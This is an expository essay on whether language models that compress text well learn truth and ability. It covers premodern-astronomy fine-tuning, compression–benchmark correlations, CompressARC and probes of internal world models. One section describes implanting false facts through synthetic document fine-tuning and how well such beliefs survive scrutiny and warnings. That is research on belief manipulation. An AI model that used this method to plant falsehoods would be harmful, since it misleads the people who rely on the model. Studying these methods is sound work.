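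De Bernardis next fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on narrower material, in this case English translations of works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *On the Heavens* and Sacrobosco's medieval textbook on the sphere, with some general text mixed in. The network then completed each of 112 unfinished sentences, written in an old-fashioned style, 15 times. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the completions.

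The network did occasionally generate references to a moving earth. One completion contains "the whole earth moves on its axis", but the surrounding passage about Saturn and the zodiac makes no sense. About 94% of the completions were only partly coherent. References to a moving earth were also more common before training on the astronomy texts (8.3% of completions) than afterwards (5.7%), so their source was already in the general books.

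De Bernardis argues that if the filter worked, the network must have recombined patterns from the remaining text, but acknowledges that some modern ideas may have slipped through. That seems quite likely, because there was too little premodern text to train on, so the general corpus included fairly recent books. Even a filter that removed every modern idea could leave the ancient idea that the earth moves, which Aristotle and Ptolemy both describe in order to reject it.

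Claims that the earth is at the centre became rarer too, falling from 3.3% to 1.9%. Completions with no clear position rose from 41% to 55%, and those with hedges such as "it would seem" rose from 11.6% to 20.2%. The network learned the old astronomers' style more readily than their doctrine. It could not have calculated where Mars should be, so the errors in Ptolemy's system could not have led it towards a better one. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what a capable compressor would do with the same books.

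The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an existing model that had almost certainly been trained on modern astronomy. De Bernardis fine-tuned it on the same old texts and collected 560 completions from each version. This time each completion had separate labels for the position it took and its explanatory frame. A premodern frame explains the sky with celestial spheres or epicycles, and a modern one with orbits around the sun.

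| Completions by Qwen2.5-7B | Before fine-tuning | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| In a premodern frame | 35.2% | 65.4% |
| Earth-centred | 8.2% | 15.9% |
| Sun-centred or with a moving earth | 21.4% | 2.7% |
| Earth-centred, among those in a premodern frame | 24.3% | 23.5% |
| Sun-centred, among those in a premodern frame | 12.7% | 2.2% |

De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning changed Qwen's frame much more than its position. Earth-centred completions almost doubled, but they remained just under a quarter of premodern completions. If that share had stayed at exactly its earlier 23.5% while premodern completions rose to 65.4%, 15.4% of all completions would have been Earth-centred, close to the actual 15.9%. The increase therefore came almost entirely from Qwen using the premodern frame more often. The pattern held when De Bernardis defined the labels more strictly. The size of the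 shift is slightly uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 30.9% for the premodern frame before fine-tuning.

The positions were less stable than this suggests. Sun-centred completions nearly disappeared, and became much rarer even within the premodern frame. The earth-centred share of completions that took a side rose from 28% to 86%, but most of the lost sun-centred completions became noncommittal. Only 19 of the 560 changed from sun-centred to earth-centred.

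The fine-tuned Qwen retained its modern astronomy, since about two-thirds of its completions were still sun-centred when it used a modern frame. This fits the idea that a model stores several accounts and chooses between them by source label. The old-fashioned style of the prompts was itself such a label, so the figures don't show how often the model would put the earth at the centre when answering a question in modern English.

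A better test would use a large model trained from scratch on historical text alone, and several such models now exist. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens from before 1913, about 1,800 times as much text as De Bernardis had. To keep modern ideas out of the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, they restricted its answers to vocabulary from the historical sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish, lists a family of models called Ranke-4B whose training text ends at various dates between 1913 and 1946.

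*Introducing talkie* by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describes the largest of these models. It has 13 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They also released a second model with the same design, trained on modern text with the same amount of computation, which makes controlled comparisons possible.

All of these corpora end centuries too late to test Copernicus's theory, and there is probably not enough earlier text to train such a model. But they could test later cases, such as continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. A training corpus ending in 1930 would include much of his evidence along with the majority's dismissal of it.

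### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also take a model that has learned the truth and train it on a coherent false account. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. Researchers then train a second model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3. For each fact they used 40,000 documents, totaling about 20 million tokens, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents all drew on a description of a world in which the claim is true, including the claim's causes and consequences. For the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the description might have to explain why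 a year is still the same length.

The false facts varied in plausibility. Some were news events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. Others were technical errors that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The researchers called the least plausible ones egregious, including the cubic law of gravity.

Researchers tested how deeply a model had absorbed a claim by checking whether it used the claim in other tasks. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.

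They also pressured the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find errors in a passage based on the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they checked whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

The models generally held on to plausible falsehoods in these tests, used them in distant inferences, and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent of them. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model that reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens changed sides in at most 10% of cases.

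Models did not hold to egregious falsehoods consistently. The model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, a classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it missed the most plausible ones.

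The best predictor of success in implanting a falsehood was the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts. In terms of code length, the falsehoods that took the most bits to encode tended to be the hardest to implant.

This fits the idea that a falsehood takes more bits to encode when it conflicts with many other facts. A wrong law of gravity conflicts with what people write about orbits, tides and satellites, while a false claim about a golfer's decision conflicts with almost nothing else. But people also state the correct law of gravity often, and that repetition alone could make it hard to overwrite. Slocum and colleagues grouped the facts by plausibility, so their results can't separate the two explanations. That would require comparing a fact that people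 often repeat but that has few consequences, such as a famous date, with one that they seldom state but that has many.

Their experiments on the documents themselves bear more directly on the round-earth argument. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description would repeat the claim when asked, but one trained on the same number of varied documents was much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. Consistency among the documents also mattered more than how realistic they looked, and citing real institutions, invented ones or none made little difference. Many contexts and a consistent account, which are supposed to favour the truth, also helped models learn falsehoods.

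In pretraining, a false account of gravity conflicts with millions of pages on related subjects, and each wrong prediction adds to the loss. In fine-tuning, the web pages in the mixture rarely concern the implanted subject, so most resistance to the falsehood has to come from what the model already learned. The narrow training also has side effects, such as a tendency to mention the subject unprompted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer documents, or adding unrelated text, reduces the corresponding bias in the model's internal activity.

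Researchers also disagree about whether to call the results beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a fine-tuned model may be playing a role or may hold the claim only in some contexts. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, checkable beliefs.

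Slocum and colleagues tested the role-play explanation by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model did well on direct questions but gave up the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The fine-tuned models mostly kept the claim when told to do the same, so they were doing more than pretending on instruction.

### Warnings and labels

An ideal compressor would learn that certain claims appear only under certain labels. Fine-tuned models often fail to do this. Slocum and colleagues labelled every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The label weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the others. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, describes the same failure with documents marked as fictional, an effect known as negation neglect.

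*LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report, describes models trained on the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres, along with warnings that the claim was false. The models still predicted that he would easily beat an amateur runner. When specific corrections were added, such as the name of the real winner, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9%.

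One possible explanation is that the warnings did not help with prediction. In the flat-earther calculation, a newsletter heading saves bits because it appears above some documents and not others. If every document about Sheeran's medal carries a warning, a network can predict the claim equally well without connecting it to the warning. The training text also has no examples of what to say about the medal when the warning is absent.

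In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provided that contrast. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each false fact in a tag before the documents that assumed it. They also included documents with true facts in the tag, and ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag.

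They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general rule that whatever appears in the tag is true in the text that follows. Its internal activity showed little sign that it treated these facts as false. When challenged, it gave them up more readily than a model fine-tuned on a single fact, and egregious facts were again among the weakest.

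Training with the tag also did less damage to the model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model trained with tags kept most of it. Reliably labelling where a falsehood applies may therefore protect the rest of what a model has learned.

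### Common misconceptions

Ordinary web text contains coherent falsehoods that nobody planted. Many people believe that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, and they repeat the claim in much the same words. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat such misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, many of which invite a popular but false answer.

The best model at the time was the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. Even with a prompt telling it to be helpful, it answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones.

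That result counts against the simplest version of claim C, because the larger models of the time were also better at predicting text. If most people who discuss a question repeat a myth, a model that predicts them well will repeat it too. A weaker model may give a vague answer that avoids the error.

Later work suggests that models can distinguish what is true from what people commonly say, but do not always act on the distinction. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity on the question alone to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The researchers take this as evidence that the model infers from the question what kind of speaker is likely to answer. They also trained models on artificial equations from truthful and untruthful speakers. The models extended a speaker's truthfulness to new operations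 only if the truthful speakers shared recognisable features.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models recognise what is true or what sounds true at different points in pretraining. The researchers showed models example claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tested them on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that has learned to recognise what sounds true will get these wrong. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between recognising what was true and what only sounded true. Loss normally falls throughout pretraining, so better compression did not bring steady improvement on this test.

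Much of the later progress on TruthfulQA came from post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model to be a useful assistant. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model was only slightly better on the test than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, before post-training, but much better after training on human feedback.

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, so it probably did not teach GPT-4 all the correct answers. More plausibly, it trained the model to answer as a careful speaker would, using knowledge from pretraining. If so, a model can learn the truth from pretraining on a broad corpus and still give false answers. But the questions have been public since 2021, and developers may have trained later models on them or on similar corrections, so high scores are now weaker evidence of general truthfulness.

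Further training can also make a model less truthful. *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) describes models trained to imitate students with misconceptions, with the aim of personalising teaching. The researchers used TruthfulQA to check for harm outside the lessons and reported what they called regressive side effects. They proposed special tokens to mark when the model should speak as a student, another use of a source label.

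## Whether models that compress better are more capable

Claim B holds that compressing well is intelligence, or at least produces it. If so, language models that need fewer bits to encode a text should also do better on tests of ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested this on 31 publicly available models, using each model's average score on 12 benchmarks as a practical measure of its intelligence.

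The benchmarks covered general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area, the researchers collected about 100 million characters of matching text: web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. The text dated from June to October 2023, which made it less likely that the models had trained on it. The researchers compared code lengths in bits per character and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, since having more of the preceding text improves a model's predictions. They tested base models because post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to different kinds of text.

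Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a falling line. Compression of fresh text alone could predict a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The line also fitted models with unusual designs, such as Jamba, which is only partly a transformer.

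However, the correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the test, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or general knowledge with compression of code. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation. These models scored higher than their compression implied, and the high probabilities they gave to some test questions suggested that they had been trained on those questions. Leaving them out was reasonable, but their results show that a score can rise without any improvement in how a model compresses other text. Huang and colleagues call the relationship a universal principle, but 31 models from one short period cannot establish that.

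### A straight line or a curve

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), Xuyang, Luo and colleagues compared several newer programming models on the three Python tests that Huang and colleagues had used, but found no clear correlation between the models' scores and their bits per character.

They attribute this largely to the tests. A base model may be able to solve a problem but write the answer in the wrong format, or leave a placeholder such as "TODO" where the code should be. Another may score too high because its developers mixed test-like exercises into its pretraining data.

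To compare the models fairly, the researchers fine-tuned each one briefly on the same 4,995 exercises, stopping once no more than 1% of its answers to a Python test were empty. One StarCoder2 model gave 136 empty answers before this training and one afterwards. The researchers then used a broader set of tests, which covered writing, explaining and repairing code in several languages and predicting what code would do. They measured compression on 3,900 files from GitHub projects that began in 2024.

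With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. A straight line fitted the scores themselves less well. In a logarithmic relationship, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the straight line found earlier was only the tail of this curve.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a model's score doubles whenever its code length falls by 0.2 bits per character.

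| Bits per character | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The first reduction adds 10 points and the last adds 40, so the curvature is obvious over the whole range. But if all the models in a study fall between 0.5 and 0.4 bits per character, their scores run from 40% to 56.6%. At 0.45 bits per character, the curve gives 47.6% and a straight line gives 48.3%. That 0.7-point difference is too small to detect when the typical error is 3 points, and it is even smaller at the weaker end of the curve.

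The curve can't continue forever either, because below about 0.24 bits per character it would predict scores above 100%. Its shape also depends on how hard the tests are. Easy tests leave strong models little room to improve, while on very hard ones most models score near zero. The logarithm therefore describes how these models score on these tests, not a law of intelligence.

The strong correlation also depends on averaging over many tests. It was weaker for individual tasks and for the database language SQL. On one multilingual benchmark, it largely disappeared, partly because some Qwen models filled their answers with repetitions and meaningless characters.

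### Newer measures

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) uses newly published text for each round of testing, so developers have little chance to train on it beforehand. The July 2026 round covered 80 base models and 7,000 samples of 14 kinds of text, from fiction to C++ code. On average, a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion weights compressed the text to 6.0% of its original size, and a Falcon model with half a billion weights compressed it to 9.9%.

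They then compared compression of scientific papers and code with accuracy on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was −0.884. The relationship that Huang and colleagues reported therefore still held two years later for a larger and mostly newer group of models.

How models compare depends a good deal on which text they compress. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, from 2023, compresses English fiction to 10.18% of its size, and an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 2025 compresses it to 10.21%, but they compress Python code to 5.96% and 4.74%. Tan and colleagues found a similar split across all 80 models after adjusting for general differences between them. Models that did unusually well on scientific papers also tended to do well on code, with a correlation of 0.838, but results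 on code and news had almost no correlation (−0.015). Compressing text seems to involve several partly separate skills.

Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, relate compression to what it costs to run a model. Their measure is

information capacity = (bits saved per token + b) / log2(operations per token)

The bits saved are the size of the original text minus its code length. The researchers chose the constant b so that models of different sizes in the same family get nearly the same value. This lets developers use a small model's results to predict how well a large one will compress text. The researchers used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to predict the code length of the 72-billion-weight version to within 0.5%.

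Information capacity is less suitable for comparing abilities across model families. If a model's tokeniser cuts text into longer pieces, the model saves more bits per token even when it predicts the text no better. Across models, the correlation between information capacity and the average amount of text per token was above 0.98. Yuan and colleagues count longer tokens as a real advantage because a model then needs less computation to process the same text, but counting them makes a link between information capacity and test scores hard to interpret.

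For example, they point out that the Gemma 3 family has a much lower information capacity on code than Qwen3 or Ministral 3. They add that its 12-billion-weight model also scored far lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Tan and colleagues measured the base versions of the same models with a method that divides by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens.

| Model | C++, compressed size (%) | Python, compressed size (%) | LiveCodeBench score |
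|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion weights | 3.68 | 4.82 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 3.63 | 4.74 | 57.5 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion weights | 3.71 | 4.84 | 61.6 |

By this measure, the three base models compress code almost equally well, so differences in compression can hardly explain the gap in test scores. Yuan and colleagues used the highest scores in the developers' reports. Those scores probably come from the finished assistants, not the base models, so post-training is a more likely cause of the gap.

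In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) apply the idea to agentic systems, in which a model works with tools such as a search engine or a program that checks its answers. They count the bits a system needs to reproduce a target and measure each tool's value by how many bits it saves. In one experiment, a model encoded the moves of 100 chess games. It needed 9.8 bits per move when it treated a game as ordinary text, and 6.5 when a chess program listed the legal moves. In another experiment, encoding the answer to a question took 24.5 bits on average with no documents, 21.5 with irrelevant documents and 6.2 with relevant ones.

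This method can detect progress on tasks that no system yet completes. Success rates of 2^−100 and 2^−10 both look like zero, but their code lengths differ by 90 bits. In other cases the method adds little information beyond the success rate. With feedback from a checking program, a system produced acceptable protein sequences 98% of the time instead of 68%, and the average code length fell from 403 to 28 bits. The first average implies that each failure adds roughly 1,250 bits, so 30 fewer failures per hundred attempts account for the whole reduction.

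The method doesn't count the length of the tools. If a document contains the answer, the answer takes fewer bits to encode, but only because the information has moved from the message to the document. Qin and Zhang also define ability as code length, so their experiments can't show that code length tracks ability measured another way. They describe the experiments as small and exploratory.

### Explaining the correlation

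Better compression and higher scores could go together because both result from scale. Developers who use more weights, data and computation usually improve both. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts compression from size alone:

compressed size in % = 3.2 × P^(−0.29) + 5.33

P is the number of weights in billions. The curve gives 7.1% for a model with 8 billion weights and 6.5% for one with 30 billion. It accounts for 91.5% of the variation among the 80 models.

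Model size could produce most of the correlation between compression and MMLU scores. If the two were related only through size, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with the size curve. For compression, that correlation is √0.915, or about 0.96. If it were 0.92 for MMLU, the product would be 0.88, as strong as the correlation Tan and colleagues found. They did not hold size constant when they compared compression with MMLU.

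A defender of claim B can reply that scale increases ability by improving compression, so the two explanations don't compete. Pretraining adjusts a network only to reduce code length, so additional weights and data have to improve ability through that process. Yuan and colleagues measured TinyLlama, a small model, at several points in its training and found that its code length on mixed text fell from 3.29 bits per token after 500 billion training tokens to 2.74 after 3 trillion.

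This is a good reply to the simplest form of the objection. But two networks with the same loss can have learned different things, and training data can include material close to the tests, as it apparently did for the Qwen models. A more informative test would compare models that have the same loss but different sizes and training histories. If their scores differed, something other than compression would have to explain the difference.

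Compression and ability diverge more clearly after post-training. Yuan and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at compressing ordinary text, and that the more elaborate recent methods reduce compression more. For the Seed-OSS model with 36 billion weights, information capacity fell from 0.176 to 0.160, which implies that code length rose from 2.6 to about 3.2 bits per token. Yet the post-trained model is usually more useful, because it has learned to follow instructions and reason at length.

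One possible reply is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Du and colleagues as evidence that pretraining loss reliably predicts performance after post-training. Post-training may also worsen compression partly by making the model overconfident. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues made a Qwen3 base model's probabilities more extreme without changing their order. Its code length rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, although its top prediction for each token stayed the same. If post-training has a similar effect, it can make a model compress worse without removing any of its knowledge.

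Even so, the comparison of Gemma, Qwen and Ministral suggests that finished models can differ greatly in ability when their base versions compress equally well. Compression is better evidence of how good the base model is than of what the finished model can do.

Dedicated file compressors are a problem for the stronger claim that compression is the same thing as intelligence. The program that won the Hutter Prize in July 2026 compresses Wikipedia almost as well as Llama 2 does, not counting the size of Llama 2's weights, but only Llama 2 can hold a conversation about the articles.

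The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama 2, which had to compress the file in small separate pieces, while a contest program can specialise in this one file. It is also a little unfair to the file compressor, which can't reply to questions. A file compressor could still be given a multiple-choice test, using the method that turns gzip into a predictor and choosing the answer that adds the fewest bits to the question. Huang and colleagues tested language models on MMLU questions in much the same way, choosing the answer with the highest probability. None of the correlation studies included a file compressor, so they don't show how one would score.

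A better reply is that most of the bits a compressor saves come from spelling, common phrases and grammar, and only a few from following what a text means. A file compressor could capture most of the first kind of saving and almost none of the second. On Tan and colleagues' curve, going from 8 to 30 billion weights reduces the compressed size by only about 0.5% of the original size. Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that compression is intelligence. It supports the narrower claim that small differences in compression tend to reflect differences in ability among networks that already predict language well. Huang and colleagues also limit their finding to well-trained models.

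### Solving puzzles by compression alone

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) tested more directly whether reducing description length can produce ability. Its system, CompressARC, is a network with only 76,000 weights and no pretraining, and it learns only from the puzzle it is given to solve.

The puzzles come from the benchmark ARC-AGI-1 and consist of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as moving every object one cell to the right. The solver then gets one more input grid and has to produce the matching output.

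*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to solve the puzzles with two-part codes, by gradually refining models of the grids to shorten the total description. Liao and Gu start from the shortest program that prints every grid in the puzzle, with anything allowed in place of the missing output. If the program is short because it uses the hidden rule, it should produce the missing output by the same rule.

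Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses gradient descent instead. The network turns random noise into a probability for each colour in every cell, including the cells of the missing grid. Training then adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of the noise to reduce

KL(noise distribution ‖ standard noise) + cross-entropy(known grids)

The first term is approximately how many bits are needed to specify the noise, and the second is how many are needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to either term. As the network finds a rule that encodes the known outputs in few bits, it applies the same calculation to the missing one. After 2,000 training steps, the researchers take their answers from the network's predictions.

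CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. A conventional image-processing network that also trained only on the puzzle at hand solved 0.75%. CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around the benchmark.

This is far below the best scores on the benchmark. Liao and Gu list scores of 40.3% for a network trained only on ARC puzzles and 87.5% for a 2024 system based on a large language model. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to its results page, *Claude Opus 5*. A brute-force search through possible rules, with no neural network, solved 40% of a private set of puzzles. The sets of puzzles differ, so these comparisons are approximate.

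CompressARC is still useful evidence because it avoids the main difficulties with the correlations. Its network is tiny and can't have memorised the answers from its training data. The results support the claim that reducing code length can lead to a correct rule, at least for some puzzles.

It is less certain how much of this success is due to compression. Liao and Gu designed the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference by default, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve this design. In Solomonoff's terms, they chose a programming language in which the rules of such puzzles tend to be short.

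The loss also treats the length of the weights as fixed. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights take up 1.2 million bits, while a plain list of the colours in a 30 by 30 grid takes about 3,000, so the complete program is much longer than the puzzle it prints. Because the loss doesn't include the size of the weights, any preference for simple rules must come partly from the network's design, as in pretraining. The conventional network differed from CompressARC in both design and training objective. To isolate the effect of compression, one would have to keep CompressARC's design and remove the noise term from its loss.

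## What models represent internally

Neither test scores nor code lengths show how a network arrives at its predictions. The round-earth argument implies that a good compressor contains one compact model of the world that it uses for many kinds of prediction, rather than many special rules. Researchers look for such a model in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input.

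Some of the best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 by 8 board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move in a game from the moves before it. The networks received no description of the board, but nearly all the moves they predicted were legal, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from the networks' activations.

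### What a probe can show

They did this with a probe, a small separate model that takes activations as its input and predicts some property, such as whether a square is empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the probe's weights using examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on other examples. The test is essential because a linear probe with more weights than examples can fit almost any set of answers. With 4,096 activations and 1,000 cities, it can fit even a random list of latitudes.

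A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A complicated probe may also compute part of the answer itself. For example, the moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from activations that recorded only the moves.

Probe results also depend on what researchers look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that probes of Othello networks gave different results depending on whether researchers described the board in the usual way or inverted it according to whose turn it was. If probes can read several descriptions from the same activations, they can't show which one the network relies on.

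Changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its output gives stronger evidence. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the AI research company Goodfire, describes a network that learned to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley from the current image and the direction in which the car accelerated. The network's activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. The network therefore used the curve to represent position.

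The post also lists findings from language models. For example, activations for the months form a loop, and activations for years form a smooth curve. The car is a clearer example than any of these, but its network was trained on images of a physical system rather than text about one.

### Places on a map

An early study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021), compared the arrangement of city and country names inside several models with the real arrangement of the places. The models generally contained limited geographic information, and the larger ones did best. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could read places and dates from a language model's activations. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes a linear probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of DeBERTa-v2, an earlier type of language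 model.

A probe may predict city locations well partly because it can identify the country. If it could detect only that a name was Japanese, it could place every Japanese city in the middle of Japan and be wrong by a few hundred kilometres, a small error on a world map. In *More than Correlation*, the probe did cluster cities within their own countries, and it placed China and Japan too close together. A harder test is whether the probe can arrange cities correctly within a country.

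*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines London and Los Angeles. The researchers grouped activations for different locations without using the coordinates, then plotted the groups on a map. Any compact regions therefore had to come from the model. The results were mixed, and some patterns were too incoherent to support useful inferences about location.

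In the example with 1,000 cities, the short description consisted of coordinates and a formula for distance. Probes provide evidence for the coordinates but little for the formula. *More than Correlation* also trained a probe using geographic distances, and the probe had a low error, but this doesn't show that the language model itself calculates distances.

The probe results also don't show whether a model represents the earth as a sphere or a plane. Auckland is at about 175° east and Honolulu at about 158° west, so they are 27 degrees of longitude apart on a globe but 333 degrees apart on a rectangular map that ends in the middle of the Pacific. Few cities lie near that edge, so a probe can score well at predicting latitude and longitude whether or not the model represents the map's two edges as joined.

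A researcher can also train a probe to predict positions on a globe, as *There is a globe in your LLM* describes for Llama 2. This probe and one that predicts flat coordinates could both succeed on the same model, much as probes can find more than one description of an Othello board. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes networks trained on an artificial world made from the locations of 5,075 real cities. The researchers made it flat because linear probes can read flat coordinates easily. They note that a network has no fundamental reason to represent the world as a plane rather than a sphere or any other geometry.

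In 2025 a blogger drew world maps from the answers of many language models. For each point on a grid, the blogger asked a model whether that latitude and longitude was on land or water, then shaded the point according to the relative probabilities of the two answers. At the usual spacing of 2 degrees, a map took 180 × 90 = 16,200 questions.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, produced a map that was all land. The map from the 7-billion-weight version showed smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. The maps from the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and from GPT-4.1 had much sharper coastlines.

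The smooth blobs suggest that the smaller models had learned that nearby coordinates tend to have the same answer. A model that had memorised individual places should have shown spots of land around big cities, which people write about most. Learning the general pattern is compression in the sense of the round-earth argument, since a few rough ovals take far fewer bits to describe than a list of places.

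One reader objected that the training text probably includes large tables of coordinates. This would explain where the information came from, but the model would still have to generalise from the tables to points they don't list. A more serious limitation is that latitude and longitude already form a flat grid, so a model could draw a perfect map from them without any information about distances or about the map's east and west edges meeting. The maps may also understate what a model knows, because someone who can draw the continents from memory may still struggle with questions about coordinates.

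### The streets of Manhattan

A network can pass the usual tests of a world model and still lack a coherent one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training models on directions for taxi rides. They took the starting points and destinations of real rides in Manhattan and represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "east".

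The researchers prepared three sets of routes through the city and trained a separate transformer on each. The first set contained the shortest paths, the second contained paths that would be shortest if traffic changed the effective length of some streets, and the third contained random walks. The transformer trained on the shortest paths had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

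The networks gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also identify the current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated the same place consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible afterwards. If they reach different intersections, some sequence of directions will usually be possible from one but not the other. The last two columns of the table show how often the networks handled each case correctly.

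| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Differences between places recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each network's directions implied. Even for the network trained on random walks, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the same rate. The map reconstructed from those directions was much closer to the real one.

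The researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen direction with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The training routes averaged about 41 tokens, so at 1% about two-thirds of trips would contain no detour. That is close to the 66% success rate, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

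A model can predict the next turn accurately despite all this because many different places allow the same next turn. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It has no information about the board, but it can make an illegal move only once a column is full.

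A network can greatly reduce its loss without merging its representations of two routes that lead to the same corner. If it learns separately what follows each route, its predictions can be just as good as if it had stored the corner once.

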